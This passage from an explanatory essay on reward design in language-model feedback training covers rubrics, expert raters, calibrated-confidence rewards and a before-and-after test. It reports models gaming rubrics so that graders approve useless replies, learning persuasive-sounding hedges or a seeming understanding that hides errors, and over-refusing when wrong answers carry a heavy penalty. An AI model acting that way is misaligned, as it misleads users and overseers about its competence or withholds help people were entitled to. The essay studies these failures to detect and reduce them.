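Separate scores can also show what kind of improvement a model has made, which a single score would hide. AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, scores analysis and presentation separately. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 120 points higher than Gemini 4 Argon on analysis and 293 points higher on presentation. On the usual scale for such ratings, graders would prefer Carbon's analysis 67% of the time and its presentation 84%.

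A rubric, like a penalty on agreement with false beliefs, depends on a grader that can recognise the fault. In Shi and colleagues' empathy training, a judge assessed accuracy, yet factual accuracy fell, perhaps because the judge had no answer key. A rubric also leaves out whatever its writers didn't think of. A model strongly optimised against a rubric may learn to satisfy each item in a way that a grader accepts but a user finds useless.

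### Raters who can check

Better raters address the cause of the problem. If a pharmacist judges the replies about paracetamol, the reward model can learn to score the right dose above a soothing tone. Hosking and colleagues' checklist made raters give more weight to errors they had noticed, while expertise and reference material help raters notice more errors.

Ouyang and colleagues chose their raters with a screening test and generally told them to skip questions they lacked the expertise to judge. This keeps uninformed guesses out of the training data. But unless experts judge the skipped questions, the hardest ones get no feedback, and the model has to rely on habits it learned from easier ones.

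Giving the judge the evidence may also help. In the corrected version of Wen and colleagues' reading experiment, accuracy rose once the reward model could check arguments against the passage, although other parts of the set-up had also changed. Some apparent failures of feedback may therefore occur because the judge lacks necessary information.

A second model could help human raters by searching for sources, running code or listing possible errors. The rater still has to decide whether the list is right, and may stop looking for errors that aren't on it. The helper and the model being trained may also make the same mistake, especially if one company built both on the same pretrained model.

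Experts cost more than ordinary raters, so a company can afford fewer of their judgements. They may also know the subject but not the person asking. For personal questions, a company might therefore combine an expert's score for the advice with the user's account of whether the reply addressed their worry.

### Rewards for honest confidence

Telling raters to favour modesty can teach a model to sound modest. Ouyang and colleagues told theirs to reward "epistemic humility", an awareness of the limits of one's knowledge. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the resulting model, InstructGPT, said that nobody could accurately predict the result. The researchers suspect that raters had rewarded hedged answers and that the reward model had learned to favour them. Cautious wording is also just an outward sign of understanding, and it helps a reader only if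 it appears when the model is likely to be wrong.

A better reward depends on whether the answer is right. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses c points. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns an average of

p − (1 − p) × c,

which is positive only if p is greater than c / (1 + c). When c = 1, the model should answer if it is more than 50% sure. When c = 9, which might suit questions about medicine, it should be more than 90% sure.

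Training can also reward a model for stating its confidence accurately. Let q be the probability the model gives its answer, and let y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A suitable reward is

1 − (q − y)².

On average, this reward is highest when the model's stated confidence, q, equals its true chance of being right. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% confidence earns an average of 0.76, while claiming certainty earns 0.60. But this reward alone would give the maximum score to a model that always answers wrongly and states 0% confidence. Adding a point for each right answer fixes this, because the model then earns more by answering correctly than by correctly predicting that it will fail.

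Such rewards address bluffing directly, and Steyvers and colleagues' results suggest that readers benefit when wording matches a model's real confidence. But the training needs questions with known answers, so a model may learn to be honest about capital cities and still sound too sure about why someone's friend is upset. If the penalty is too high, the model may also refuse to answer questions it could help with. Artificial Analysis notes that some models have reduced guessing but become less accurate as a result.

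### A test before and after training

A developer can measure what feedback training did to a model by comparing the version saved after supervised fine-tuning with a version that then received only feedback training. If the developer also uses verifiable rewards, a third version should start from the same fine-tuned model and be trained only on those rewards.

All versions would answer the same new questions, including some where the pleasing reply differs from the correct one, as with the frightened man who has taken eight tablets. The test should also include someone equally frightened who has taken only four and can safely take two more, because otherwise a model that refuses everyone would look competent.

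People who don't know which version wrote a reply would then rate how well it seems to understand the problem or the person. Like ordinary users, they shouldn't have the answer key. For personal problems, the raters should be the people who described them.

Other scorers would measure competence, using answer keys, experts or people's private notes on what they felt. An assistant could first reduce each reply to a plain list of its claims and recommendations, to keep tone from influencing the scores. Someone would have to check the lists against the replies, since rewriting can add or remove mistakes.

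Suppose 70% of a model's replies are correct both before and after feedback training. Before training, raters say that 60% of the correct replies and 40% of the wrong ones show understanding. After training, those figures are 85% and 75%. The share of all replies rated as showing understanding has risen from 54% to 82% with no gain in accuracy, and the gap between correct and wrong replies has shrunk from 20 points to 10. Training has made the model seem to understand more and made its errors harder to spot. If accuracy had also risen to 90%, training would have built competence too, but the remaining errors would still be more convincing than errors were before.

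The test needs many wrong answers, which good models rarely give. A developer needs about 385 wrong answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 50% in the share that people accept. If each version gets 20% of questions wrong, that takes more than 1,900 questions, and more if the same people judge many replies. The test doesn't require access to private models, because the developers of open families such as OLMo and Tülu release versions from several stages of training.
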